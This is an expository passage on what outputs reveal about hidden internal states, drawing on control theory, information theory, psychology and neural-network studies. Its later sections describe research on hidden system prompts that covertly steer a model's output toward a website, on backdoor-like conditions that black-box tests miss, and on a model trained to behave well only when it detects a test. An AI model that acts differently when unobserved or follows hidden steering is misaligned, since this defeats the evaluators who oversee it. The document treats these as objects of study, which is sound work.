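If the observer sees only the position, $C = (1 \;\; 0)$ and $CA = (1 \;\; 1)$. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the observer can recover both quantities. For example, if the position is 300 metres and a second later it is 320 metres, the velocity is 20 metres per second. If the observer sees only the velocity, $C$ and $CA$ are both $(0 \;\; 1)$, so the rank is 1 and the observer cannot recover the position. Every reading is 20 metres per second, and would be the same if the train were five kilometres further on.

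Adding up a vehicle's speeds over time gives only the distance it has travelled, so an observer can work out its position from its speed only if they know where it started. *State Estimation* (2026) nonetheless treats the position as observable from the speed, on the grounds that adding up the speeds gives the position.

It takes two readings of the train's position to reveal its velocity. Repeated readings can also reveal much larger states. Suppose a ring of 1,000 cells, each containing a number, turns by one cell a second behind a wall with one small window. The observer sees one number at a time but has seen the whole state after 1,000 seconds, and the rank of the matrix is 1,000. If the ring jams, every row of the matrix is the same and the rank falls to 1. A narrow output can therefore reveal a very large state if, unlike the chess program's scores, the parts of that state last long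 enough and the system's workings bring each one to the output.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Suppose each reading of the train's position may be wrong by up to a metre. Two readings a second apart then give a velocity that may be wrong by up to 2 metres per second. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces this to 0.2 metres per second, but only because the train's velocity stays constant.

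Brains and neural networks are not linear, and in a nonlinear system, whether the outputs reveal the hidden state can depend on which state the system is in. For example, an observer might see the balance of a savings account but not its fixed interest rate. If the balance goes from £100 to £103 in a year, the rate is 3 per cent. But if the balance is zero, it stays at zero whatever the rate is. With 10 pence in the account, a year's interest at 3 per cent is too small to show after rounding to the nearest penny.

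Engineers extend Kalman's test to such systems by calculating how the output and its rates of change respond to small changes in the state. According to *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018), reconstructing the state from one variable fails if the matrix of these responses loses rank at some states, as it does for the empty savings account. Researchers therefore also use an index that averages how observable a system is over the states it passes through. All these methods need the system's equations. A network's designers have these, although they may be too large to analyse in this way. The test can't be used to show that behaviour reveals the state of a human brain, because nobody has the brain's equations.

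### Observability in language models

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied observability to language models. They treated the text in the model's context window, the recent tokens it can use, as the state that changes from step to step. If the window holds 1,000 tokens, an observer who has watched the model generate 1,000 tokens has seen everything in it. An observer who has also seen the initial text knows the window's contents from the start and, given the weights, can compute every hidden state.

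The proof is short because an ordinary language model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what it could recompute from the text. The proof fails when the model's input also includes hidden text, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that companies often put before the user's message. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of hidden input on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. They inserted one of 100 hidden tokens before sentences from a standard dataset and had the model always choose its highest-scoring next token. They then looked for the largest group of hidden tokens that led to identical text. Even after 100 generated tokens, this group contained about 35 per cent of the cases for GPT-2 and about 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B, although the internal computations differed.

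They also tried to find an input that would expose the hidden token. The best one they found was a list of numbers fed to the model in place of a word. In a GPT-2 test with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, it reduced the largest group of indistinguishable cases to about 1 per cent of the total. These figures are based on responses to one input at a time. A user who could ask many different questions under the same hidden prompt would be like Moore's observer with several copies, and could probably narrow down the candidates further.

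Another of their experiments shows that a reader can't always tell from a finite sample of output whether a model has been given a hidden prompt. The researchers optimised a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B so that the model's answer to a question about the dangers of language models began with exactly the same sentence as it did without the prompt. With the prompt, the model then told the reader to visit a website.

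Text is also an incomplete record if the model passes itself information in another form. Liu and colleagues built versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B that blended the highest-scoring tokens at each step and fed the blend back as numbers. The observer didn't know how many tokens were blended, from 1 to 20. Up to about 80 per cent of these settings in GPT-2, and 30 per cent in LLaMA-2-7B, produced the same text. They also proved that some systems with numerical feedback are unobservable even in principle, though most designs may not have this problem. They call the hidden sequences "feelings", partly in jest, and say that they are making no claim about psychology.

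### The data processing inequality

Kalman's test treats each reading as an exact number, and an exact number could carry unlimited information in its decimal places. Real output channels have a finite bandwidth. The data processing inequality limits what an observer can learn through them. Suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, as when a photocopy depends on a letter only through an earlier photocopy. Then

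$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. No way of processing $Y$, however ingenious, can produce more information about $X$ than $Y$ already contains.

The information that $Y$ and $Z$ together provide about $X$ equals $I(X;Y)$, because $Z$ adds nothing once $Y$ is known. It also equals $I(X;Z)$ plus whatever $Y$ adds once $Z$ is known, which can't be negative. Therefore $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$.

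In the example of the counter with the faulty printer, the printed word is wrong 10 per cent of the time and carries about 0.53 bits of information about the count. If a second machine reads that word and copies it with the same error rate, the final word is wrong 18 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. An observer who sees only the final word cannot recover the lost information.

Information from separate readings can add up, though. A channel with a bandwidth of $b$ bits per step can carry at most $bT$ bits in $T$ steps. Suppose each of the 1,000 cells in the turning ring holds a whole number from 0 to 255, so the full state takes 8,000 bits. If the window shows only whether the number behind it is above a threshold, each reading carries at most 1 bit and the observer needs at least 8,000 readings. If the observer can set the threshold, 8,000 readings are also enough. The observer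 sets it to 127 for every cell on the first turn, then sets it to halve each cell's remaining range on each later turn, and knows every number after eight turns.

The inequality doesn't assume linearity or require knowledge of the mechanism, so it applies to brains and neural networks as well as to counters. But $Y$ must include every route from $X$ to the observer. For example, a person's words don't limit what an observer can learn if the observer can also see the person blush. In a language model, a sampled token can't carry more information about the prompt than the final hidden state that produced its logits. But that hidden state doesn't limit the rest of the answer, because computations at later positions can also use cached results from earlier ones.

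Mutual information also does not measure how hard the information is to extract. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them might take longer than anyone can wait. An output can therefore contain a lot of information about an internal state even if no practical observer can use that information.

### Tracking a state that keeps growing

An observer of the ring can take as long as necessary because the ring's numbers don't change. In a system whose state does change, waiting doesn't help if uncertainty about the state grows faster than the outputs can reduce it. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which the observer must receive information to keep that uncertainty from growing without bound.

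Suppose a number grows eightfold at every step, and a sender who can see it sends one message per step to an observer who can't. At first, the observer knows only that the number lies in a range of width $w$. If the sender can choose among $M$ messages, the best plan is to divide the range into $M$ equal parts and say which one contains the number. The range shrinks to $w/M$ and then grows to $8w/M$. With eight possible messages (3 bits), the range keeps the same width, but with seven it grows by a seventh at each step and is more than fourteen times as wide after 20 steps.

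Small unpredictable disturbances upset this balance. If they add 0.1 to the width of the range at each step, then with eight messages the range widens by 0.1 every step, without limit. With nine messages the width settles at 0.9, and with sixteen, or 4 bits, it settles at 0.2. So with these disturbances, a growth factor of 8 requires more than 3 bits per step to keep the range bounded.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove a precise version for control, where the receiver of the messages pushes the number back towards zero, in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*. The smallest sufficient number of possible messages at each step is the first whole number above the growth factor. For a growth factor of 8, that is nine messages, or about 3.17 bits. If the number of possible messages may vary from step to step, an average of about 3 bits can be enough.

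If the growth factor is below 2, one yes-or-no message per step is enough. For example, if the factor is 1.5 and each disturbance is at most 1 in either direction, the controller needs to know only whether the number is positive or negative, and can eventually keep it within about 4 of zero. Very large disturbances, even if rare, would defeat this scheme. Kostina and colleagues therefore have the sender occasionally use a message to report whether the number is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops adjusting the number and tries larger and larger ranges until it finds the number again.

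For states with several parts, the relevant growth factors are the sizes of the eigenvalues of $A$. For an eigenvalue that is an ordinary real number, this is the factor by which the state stretches or shrinks along a particular direction at each step. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that every growing direction adds its own demand on the channel. The demands add up, so the required rate is more than

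$$\sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

bits per step, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. A system with growth factors of 8, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The third factor costs nothing, because uncertainty in that direction halves at every step without any messages.

Saberi, Farokhi and Nair prove the result for channels that make errors in *Bounded Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020), which builds on Nair's *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (2011). They require the estimate to always stay within a fixed distance of the truth. The relevant rate is therefore the zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which some code rules out mistakes entirely. For a channel that may flip any bit at random, however rarely, that rate is zero, so no code can guarantee a bounded error for a growing state. Other versions of the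 theorem tolerate occasional mistakes because they require only that the average error stay bounded.

Saberi and colleagues assume that the system is linear and passes Kalman's test, that the starting state and the disturbances stay within fixed limits, and that the observer knows $A$. If the observer knows only that the growth factor is between 7 and 9, even a number known to be exactly 10 may become anything from 70 to 90 at the next step, so there is new uncertainty to remove. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) works out the rate needed in such cases.

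Brains don't fit this description well. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that one formula covers several control problems in linear systems, but that in nonlinear systems, keeping the state near a point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region. A nonlinear system held close to an equilibrium point still obeys the formula, using the growth factors around that point. But a neuron's firing rate is bounded, so even a guess made without observing it has a bounded error. For a brain, it is more useful to ask how many bits per second an observer needs to keep the error below a small chosen limit. The answer depends on how quickly nearby brain states move apart, which nobody knows for a whole human brain.

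The theorem also assumes a sender who can see the state and choose whatever message would help the observer most. Speech and movement serve many purposes besides reporting the state of the brain, so a person's outputs could exceed the minimum rate and still leave an observer with a poor estimate of that state.

Someone with a language model's weights and the complete text can compute its hidden states without further information, even if the model samples its tokens at random, because the text includes each chosen token. Without the weights, they wouldn't know the rules that update those states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they could track the states, whatever the bandwidth.

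## Systems that behave alike but work differently

An observer who doesn't know a system's rules also faces the problem that systems working on different principles may behave in the same way. Philosophers have imagined such systems, psychologists have debated whether their theories describe them, and neural network researchers have trained some and examined their internal workings.

### Block's string-searching machine

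In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation with almost no processing. A large team of programmers first lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. It answers each later sentence the same way, using the listed conversations that begin with everything said so far.

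The machine replies sensibly to anything the questioner types, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and wrote it down beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge from them how well he plays chess.

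Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Intelligent beings don't have to process information as people do, in his view, but they need a "richness" of processing that the machine lacks. This richness may have something to do with general principles for learning and solving problems, though he admits that he can't say much more about it.

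One objection is that the list would be too long. Block takes an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, and a counterexample can refute a claim about what a concept means even if nobody could build the machine it describes.

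Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine. It could store a branching tree with one reply to each thing the questioner might say, use only the 850 words of Basic English, or imitate an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles. He accepts that such tricks only postpone the explosion. With the tree, only the questioner's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, so the number of branches falls from $10^{1500}$ to about $10^{750}$. By the questioner's sixth sentence, the tree would still have more branches than there are particles in the observable universe (roughly $10^{80}$).

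Block's reply seems sound as an argument about the concept of intelligence, but an observer can still learn something from the size of a real machine. Someone who talks for an hour, on any subject they like, to a machine that fits in a room can be confident that it isn't looking up whole conversations. It must produce most of its replies from something far more compact, though what that is remains open. Block imagines another computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so types whatever that person would type. This computer needs no list and does an enormous amount of processing, but in Block's view it is calculating trajectories, not thinking about the conversation. Rich behaviour from a machine of limited size is therefore good evidence of substantial processing, but much weaker evidence of what kind of processing it is.

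### Rival theories of the same mental task

Psychologists faced a practical version of this problem in the 1970s, when they argued about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like lists of statements. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971) showed people drawings of two block figures and asked whether the figures had the same shape. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the figures, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads at a steady speed.

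John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone couldn't settle whether mental images are stored as pictures or as propositions. A theory of imagery predicts behaviour only when it combines a representation with a process that operates on it, so a theorist can change the representation and keep the same predictions by changing the process. Similarly, a calculator that stores numbers in binary and one that stores them in decimal can give the same answer to every sum, as long as each has its own rules for carrying.

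The general recipe is simple. Suppose that the first theory's process $T$ turns one internal state into another, and that $f$ translates each of the first theory's states into a different state of the second theory. The second theory can then use the process

$$T' = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$$

which translates a state back into the first theory's terms, applies $T$, and translates the result forward again. It always ends in the counterpart of the state that the first theory predicts, so both theories predict the same response.

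Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth published replies in 1979. One difficulty for the recipe is that a person who had to carry out both translations at every step would probably take longer on some tasks than the original theory predicts, or make different errors. To avoid this, a rival theory needs its own process that takes the right time on every task, and a theorist may not be able to find a plausible one. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. In a physiological experiment published in 1999, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to a part of the visual cortex that is laid out like a map of the visual field, and people became slower at comparing striped patterns they were imagining. This is evidence against any theory in which that area plays no part in imagery, although Pylyshyn continued to deny that people use pictures in the head.

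Timing data can also be ambiguous. Saul Sternberg (1966) had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. The natural explanation is a serial process, which checks the digits one after another, but James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a parallel process, which checks them all at once, can produce exactly the same times.

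A parallel process can have a fixed total capacity that it shares equally among the digits it hasn't finished. With four digits, each gets a quarter of the capacity, and when one is finished, the other three get a third each. This process has as much work to do as the serial one and never stops working, so it finishes the list at the same time. Similarly, a cook making four dishes finishes the last one at the same time whether she makes them in turn or switches between them, as long as switching takes no time.

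Sometimes even the intermediate steps match. Suppose that a check with full capacity has the same chance of finishing in each millisecond however long it has already run, and call its rate of finishing $v$. When $k$ digits remain, each check finishes at the rate $v/k$, so the rate at which some check finishes is

$$k \times \frac{v}{k} = v$$

The serial process has the same rate. If it takes the digits in random order, an observer who saw when each check ended still could not tell which process was running.

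New tasks can help show which of several possible processes a system uses. If every dish takes exactly ten minutes, a cook who makes two dishes one after the other finishes the first after ten minutes, while a cook who keeps switching between them finishes neither until about twenty. A task that needs only the first result could therefore distinguish two processes that take the same time to finish the whole job.

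Townsend and Georgie Nozawa (1995) developed a test in which the experimenter slows the processing of each item separately. Suppose a person must check two items, each check takes 200 milliseconds, and dimming an item adds 100. A serial process takes 400 milliseconds with neither item dimmed, 500 with one and 600 with both. A parallel process in which the two checks don't share capacity takes 200, 300 and 300, because the two delays overlap. These times distinguish the two processes, but times of 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds alone wouldn't rule out a parallel process that shares a fixed capacity. It would take just as long as the serial process, because the extra work still adds up.

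### Trained networks with matching outputs

Researchers can look inside artificial neural networks to check whether two with the same outputs work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with small networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. They found two different methods.

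Suppose the sum is 9 + 5, which is 2 on a clock. The "clock" method represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five o'clock is 150, which makes 420 degrees. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The "pizza" method instead finds the point halfway between the positions of 9 and 5 on the dial, which lies in the direction of seven o'clock. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line through one o'clock and seven o'clock, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, as if the dial were cut into slices.

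The methods differ in how strongly they support their answers. A network that adds $a$ and $b$ gives a score to each possible answer $c$. In simplified form, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle for one hour. Both scores are highest for the right answer. But the pizza score is weaker when the two numbers are far apart on the dial, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 7 + 7 both give 2, but the pizza network's score for 2 is only half as high in the first case. Real networks use several circles with different values of $w$, so a pair that is far apart on one is usually closer together on another.

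Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on distance to tell the networks apart. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each number's internal representation. The pizza method uses only the average of the two representations, so the same change to either one has the same effect, while in the clock method the effects can differ. An observer with access to the scores could see the dependence on distance without opening the network, but a user who sees only the answers would detect neither difference. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network build equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. The differences in the scores don't settle that dispute, which is about how closely two computations must match to count as the same.

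Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks whose outputs match much more completely. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a point as input and giving the colour at that point as output. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and software mutated the networks behind them to make new ones. After many rounds, this produced pictures such as a skull and a butterfly. The researchers then trained new networks on the same pictures by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

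The two skull images show each network's output for every input within the picture, and they are almost identical. Kumar and colleagues found internal differences by displaying each unit's value across the whole picture. Many units in the evolved network showed recognisable, symmetrical parts of the design, while those in the trained network looked like irregular fragments. The researchers then changed individual weights. Some changes made the evolved skull open its mouth or close an eye, but changes to the trained network mostly distorted its skull in ways that made no sense for a face.

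These comparisons cover only a few pictures and rely partly on visual judgement. They also don't show that evolution itself caused the tidier structure, because Picbreeder's visitors moved from one appealing picture to another over many generations, whereas gradient descent aimed at one finished picture from the start. But the pairs do show that almost equivalent systems can have different internals, and the experiments with the weights show that two networks that draw the same skull may behave very differently once someone modifies them.

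### When behaviour requires a model of the environment

Some behaviour guarantees that a system contains particular information. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model is an estimate, for every state $s$ and action $a$, of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. For example, a robot's world model might include a 70 per cent chance that a stiff door will open if the robot pushes it.

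Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the state completely and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal may consist of several steps in order, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error satisfies

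$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the robot achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate for the door is wrong by at most about 0.07. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is wrong by at most about 0.02. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a push has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the handle, the 101-step bound allows an error of about 0.005, several times the probability itself, so the robot could be this competent without having learned that handles can break.

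The proof includes a procedure that extracts the model by, in effect, offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the robot will push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It can bet that the door will open at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it places the bet through its choice of action, perhaps by first turning left or right. The experimenter repeats the offer with $r$ equal to 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the true probability is 0.7, the best bet is "more than $r$" until $r$ reaches 7 and "at most $r$" from then on. So if an ideal robot switches at 7, the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range, and it is wider if the agent is imperfect.

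Inferring the probabilities of outcomes from an agent's choices requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices may reveal nothing definite about these probabilities, because the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work.

They also tried the procedure on an agent that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained it on random exploration of an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and it failed completely at some goals no matter how much training it had. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) weakens the original requirement. It gives a method for checking whether an agent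 is competent at the goals that concern one transition, and guarantees an estimate for each transition where the agent passes.

The theorem is compatible with Block's argument because it doesn't show how the agent works. Richens and colleagues say it proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, the complete mapping from goals and past events to actions. They say it doesn't prove that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the same series of bets would extract the same model from it. Like a minimal machine, the extracted model contains only what all systems with that behaviour have in common.

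An agent may also have false beliefs. If it chooses almost optimally according to its mistaken model, the same procedure recovers that model. To learn what the agent believes, an observer must then assume that its choices follow consistently from some model, which the observed successes alone don't establish.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Whether accurate prediction requires an understanding of the environment depends on what "understanding" includes. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws predict the same orbits from forces and also apply to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's laws.

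Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions of the rest were poor.

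The researchers also tested the model on thousands of other solar systems and searched for the simplest formula that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

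Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Networks that had learned to predict moves chose a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often put discs in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal next moves exactly right. It had apparently recovered little more of the position than it needed to predict moves. This can work because the network receives the whole list of moves each time, so a detail it doesn't use now is still available when a later move depends on it.

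The result is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem. The orbit network pursues no goals, and in one sense it has a good model of its environment, since it predicts what comes next. Vafa and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which a network has learned a world model if it tends to use that model's states when it learns a new task from a few examples. The network's failure on their test shows that it doesn't readily use masses and velocities in this way. It might still hold that information in a form that a small amount of training can't exploit.

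The failure may also come from how the researchers presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols. It had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. A network that represents space this poorly can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

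Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on the numbers themselves and varied how many past positions each network could use. They report that a network with a long history fits an ellipse to the planet's path and continues the curve, while one restricted to the most recent positions represents the force instead. The restriction removes the information that curve-fitting depends on, but two recent positions are still enough to predict the next with Newton's laws if the time between them is short. If this is right, the same type of network can learn either Kepler's method or Newton's, and knowing how much history a network can use gives an observer a clue to which it has learned.

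### What a finite set of tests can miss

The orbit network appeared to work very well until Vafa and colleagues gave it a different task. Safety testers have a similar problem, since Moore's theorem implies that for any finite set of tests, some system could pass them all and still behave differently under other conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how large the resulting errors can be when testers see only outputs.

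Imagine two self-driving cars that behave identically except in snow, where one is safe and the other is dangerous. Snow occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test drives but in at least a fraction $\delta$ of customers' drives. The tester draws $m$ test drives at random and then estimates the average harm that the car will cause in use. If $L$ is the difference in average harm between the dangerous car's drives in snow and its other drives, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for at least one of the two cars the tester's average error is at least

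$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The last factor is the probability that none of the test drives is on snow. When that happens, the two cars produce identical results, and the tester can only guess which one is on the track.

Suppose it snows on one test drive in 1,000 but on half of customers' drives, and the dangerous car does the maximum harm in snow and none otherwise. The average harm in customers' use is 0 for the safe car and 0.5 for the dangerous one. After 100 test drives, the tester still has a 90 per cent chance of having seen no snow, and no method of estimating this harm can keep the average error below about 0.11 for both cars. It takes 1,000 test drives on average to get a snowy one, and about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

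This bound assumes that the tester picks drives at random. A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can go somewhere snowy, but they have to guess the condition in advance. Srivastava also argues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some systems could have dangerous conditions that no tester with realistic computing power would find without secret information. These are worst-case results about systems with a hidden condition, and Srivastava notes that they don't show that typical trained models have one.

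Tests can also fail because a system responds to signs that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers how to test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it will follow the intended standards in every situation. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the tester observes a limited set of situations, that models can respond to clues about whether a test is under way, and that two candidate models agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tester can't tell the two models apart. The last assumption nearly states the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its input openly indicated a test and to behave differently when the indication was only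 implicit.

Santos-Grueiro also uses the data processing inequality to bound how differently a model can behave in testing and in use. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any given action can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information that all the model's observations together provide about whether it is being tested or used. A model that can't distinguish testing from use at all must therefore behave the same way in both.

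In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent crosses a grid that contains deadly lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. If this is the only difference, the guardrails carry about 0.31 bits of information about whether the agent is in a test, and the formula allows its behaviour to differ by up to 79 percentage points between testing and use. An agent that takes a risky shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing differs by 50 points. It would pass all 1,000 test layouts, but testing it on a single layout without guardrails would reveal the shortcut.

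## Human evidence on how much brain activity reaches behaviour

Researchers can measure how fast people's actions convey information, and they can also detect some things that people perceive or do mentally without showing it.

### A behavioural rate of about 10 bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who copies English text at 120 words a minute. At five characters to a word, this is 10 keystrokes a second. If all of about 30 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the rate is

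$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this amounts to about 1,000 different strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second. The least certain part of the calculation is the figure of 1 bit per character. Shannon's estimate from experiments in 1951 was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits, which would make the rate between 6 and 13 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

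Slow fingers might explain the low rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that depend less on movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 65 / 5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second for perception alone. (The preprint gives the number of arrangements as $4.3 \times 10^{16}$, but the correct figure is $4.3 \times 10^{19}$, or about $2^{65}$.) Memory contests give similar results. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds.

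Zheng and Meister collected rates for many other activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
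| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The highest figure is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the variation comes from the method of counting. Zheng and Meister calculate 13 bits per second for a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute, which is a third of the table's figure for speech. The table's figure comes from a study that accounted for how well each syllable predicts the next, but not for how well the rest of the sentence predicts it.

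Zheng and Meister compare the behavioural rate with the eye's capacity to take in information. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the behavioural rate of 10 bits per second, which gives a ratio of 100 million to one. Measuring the input at the optic nerve instead would reduce the ratio to 10 million to one, because the nerve's roughly one million fibres can together carry at most about 100 million bits per second. These figures are capacities, and an ordinary scene provides much less information than the cones could transmit because neighbouring cones usually receive similar light.

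Even with generous allowances, people take in far more information than their actions convey. But we can't infer from this how much the brain holds in between, because it could discard most of the input early on. Circuits in the retina already compress it at least tenfold. We have some reason to think that a lot of activity remains, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a person's entire behaviour conveys, and the brain has billions of neurons. Much of what those neurons transmit may overlap, though, so we can't add up their rates to find how much information the brain contains.

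### Which movements count as output

The typing estimate leaves out how hard and how long the typist presses each key, as well as yawns and blinks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't count. Zheng and Meister treat such differences as noise because they don't matter to the task and the typist probably didn't plan them.

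Discarding these variations makes sense if we want to know how fast someone can type, but an observer who wants to learn about the typist's brain may find them more useful than the text. In 2016, for example, Luca Giancardo and colleagues found that how long people held down each key helped to distinguish those with early Parkinson's disease from healthy people. Suppose the typist struck each key with one of four equally likely and distinguishable forces. A record of the forces would contain 2 bits per keystroke, or 20 bits per second, twice as much as the text. Some of this information would reflect the state of the brain and some would reflect accidents, such as a finger landing on the edge of a key.

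In a 2025 reply to Zheng and Meister, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that motor control carries more than 10 bits per second. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University (2025), where he works.

A rough calculation by Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, shows how quickly the number can grow. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each group 10 positions, and records them 10 times a second:

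$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits per second}$$

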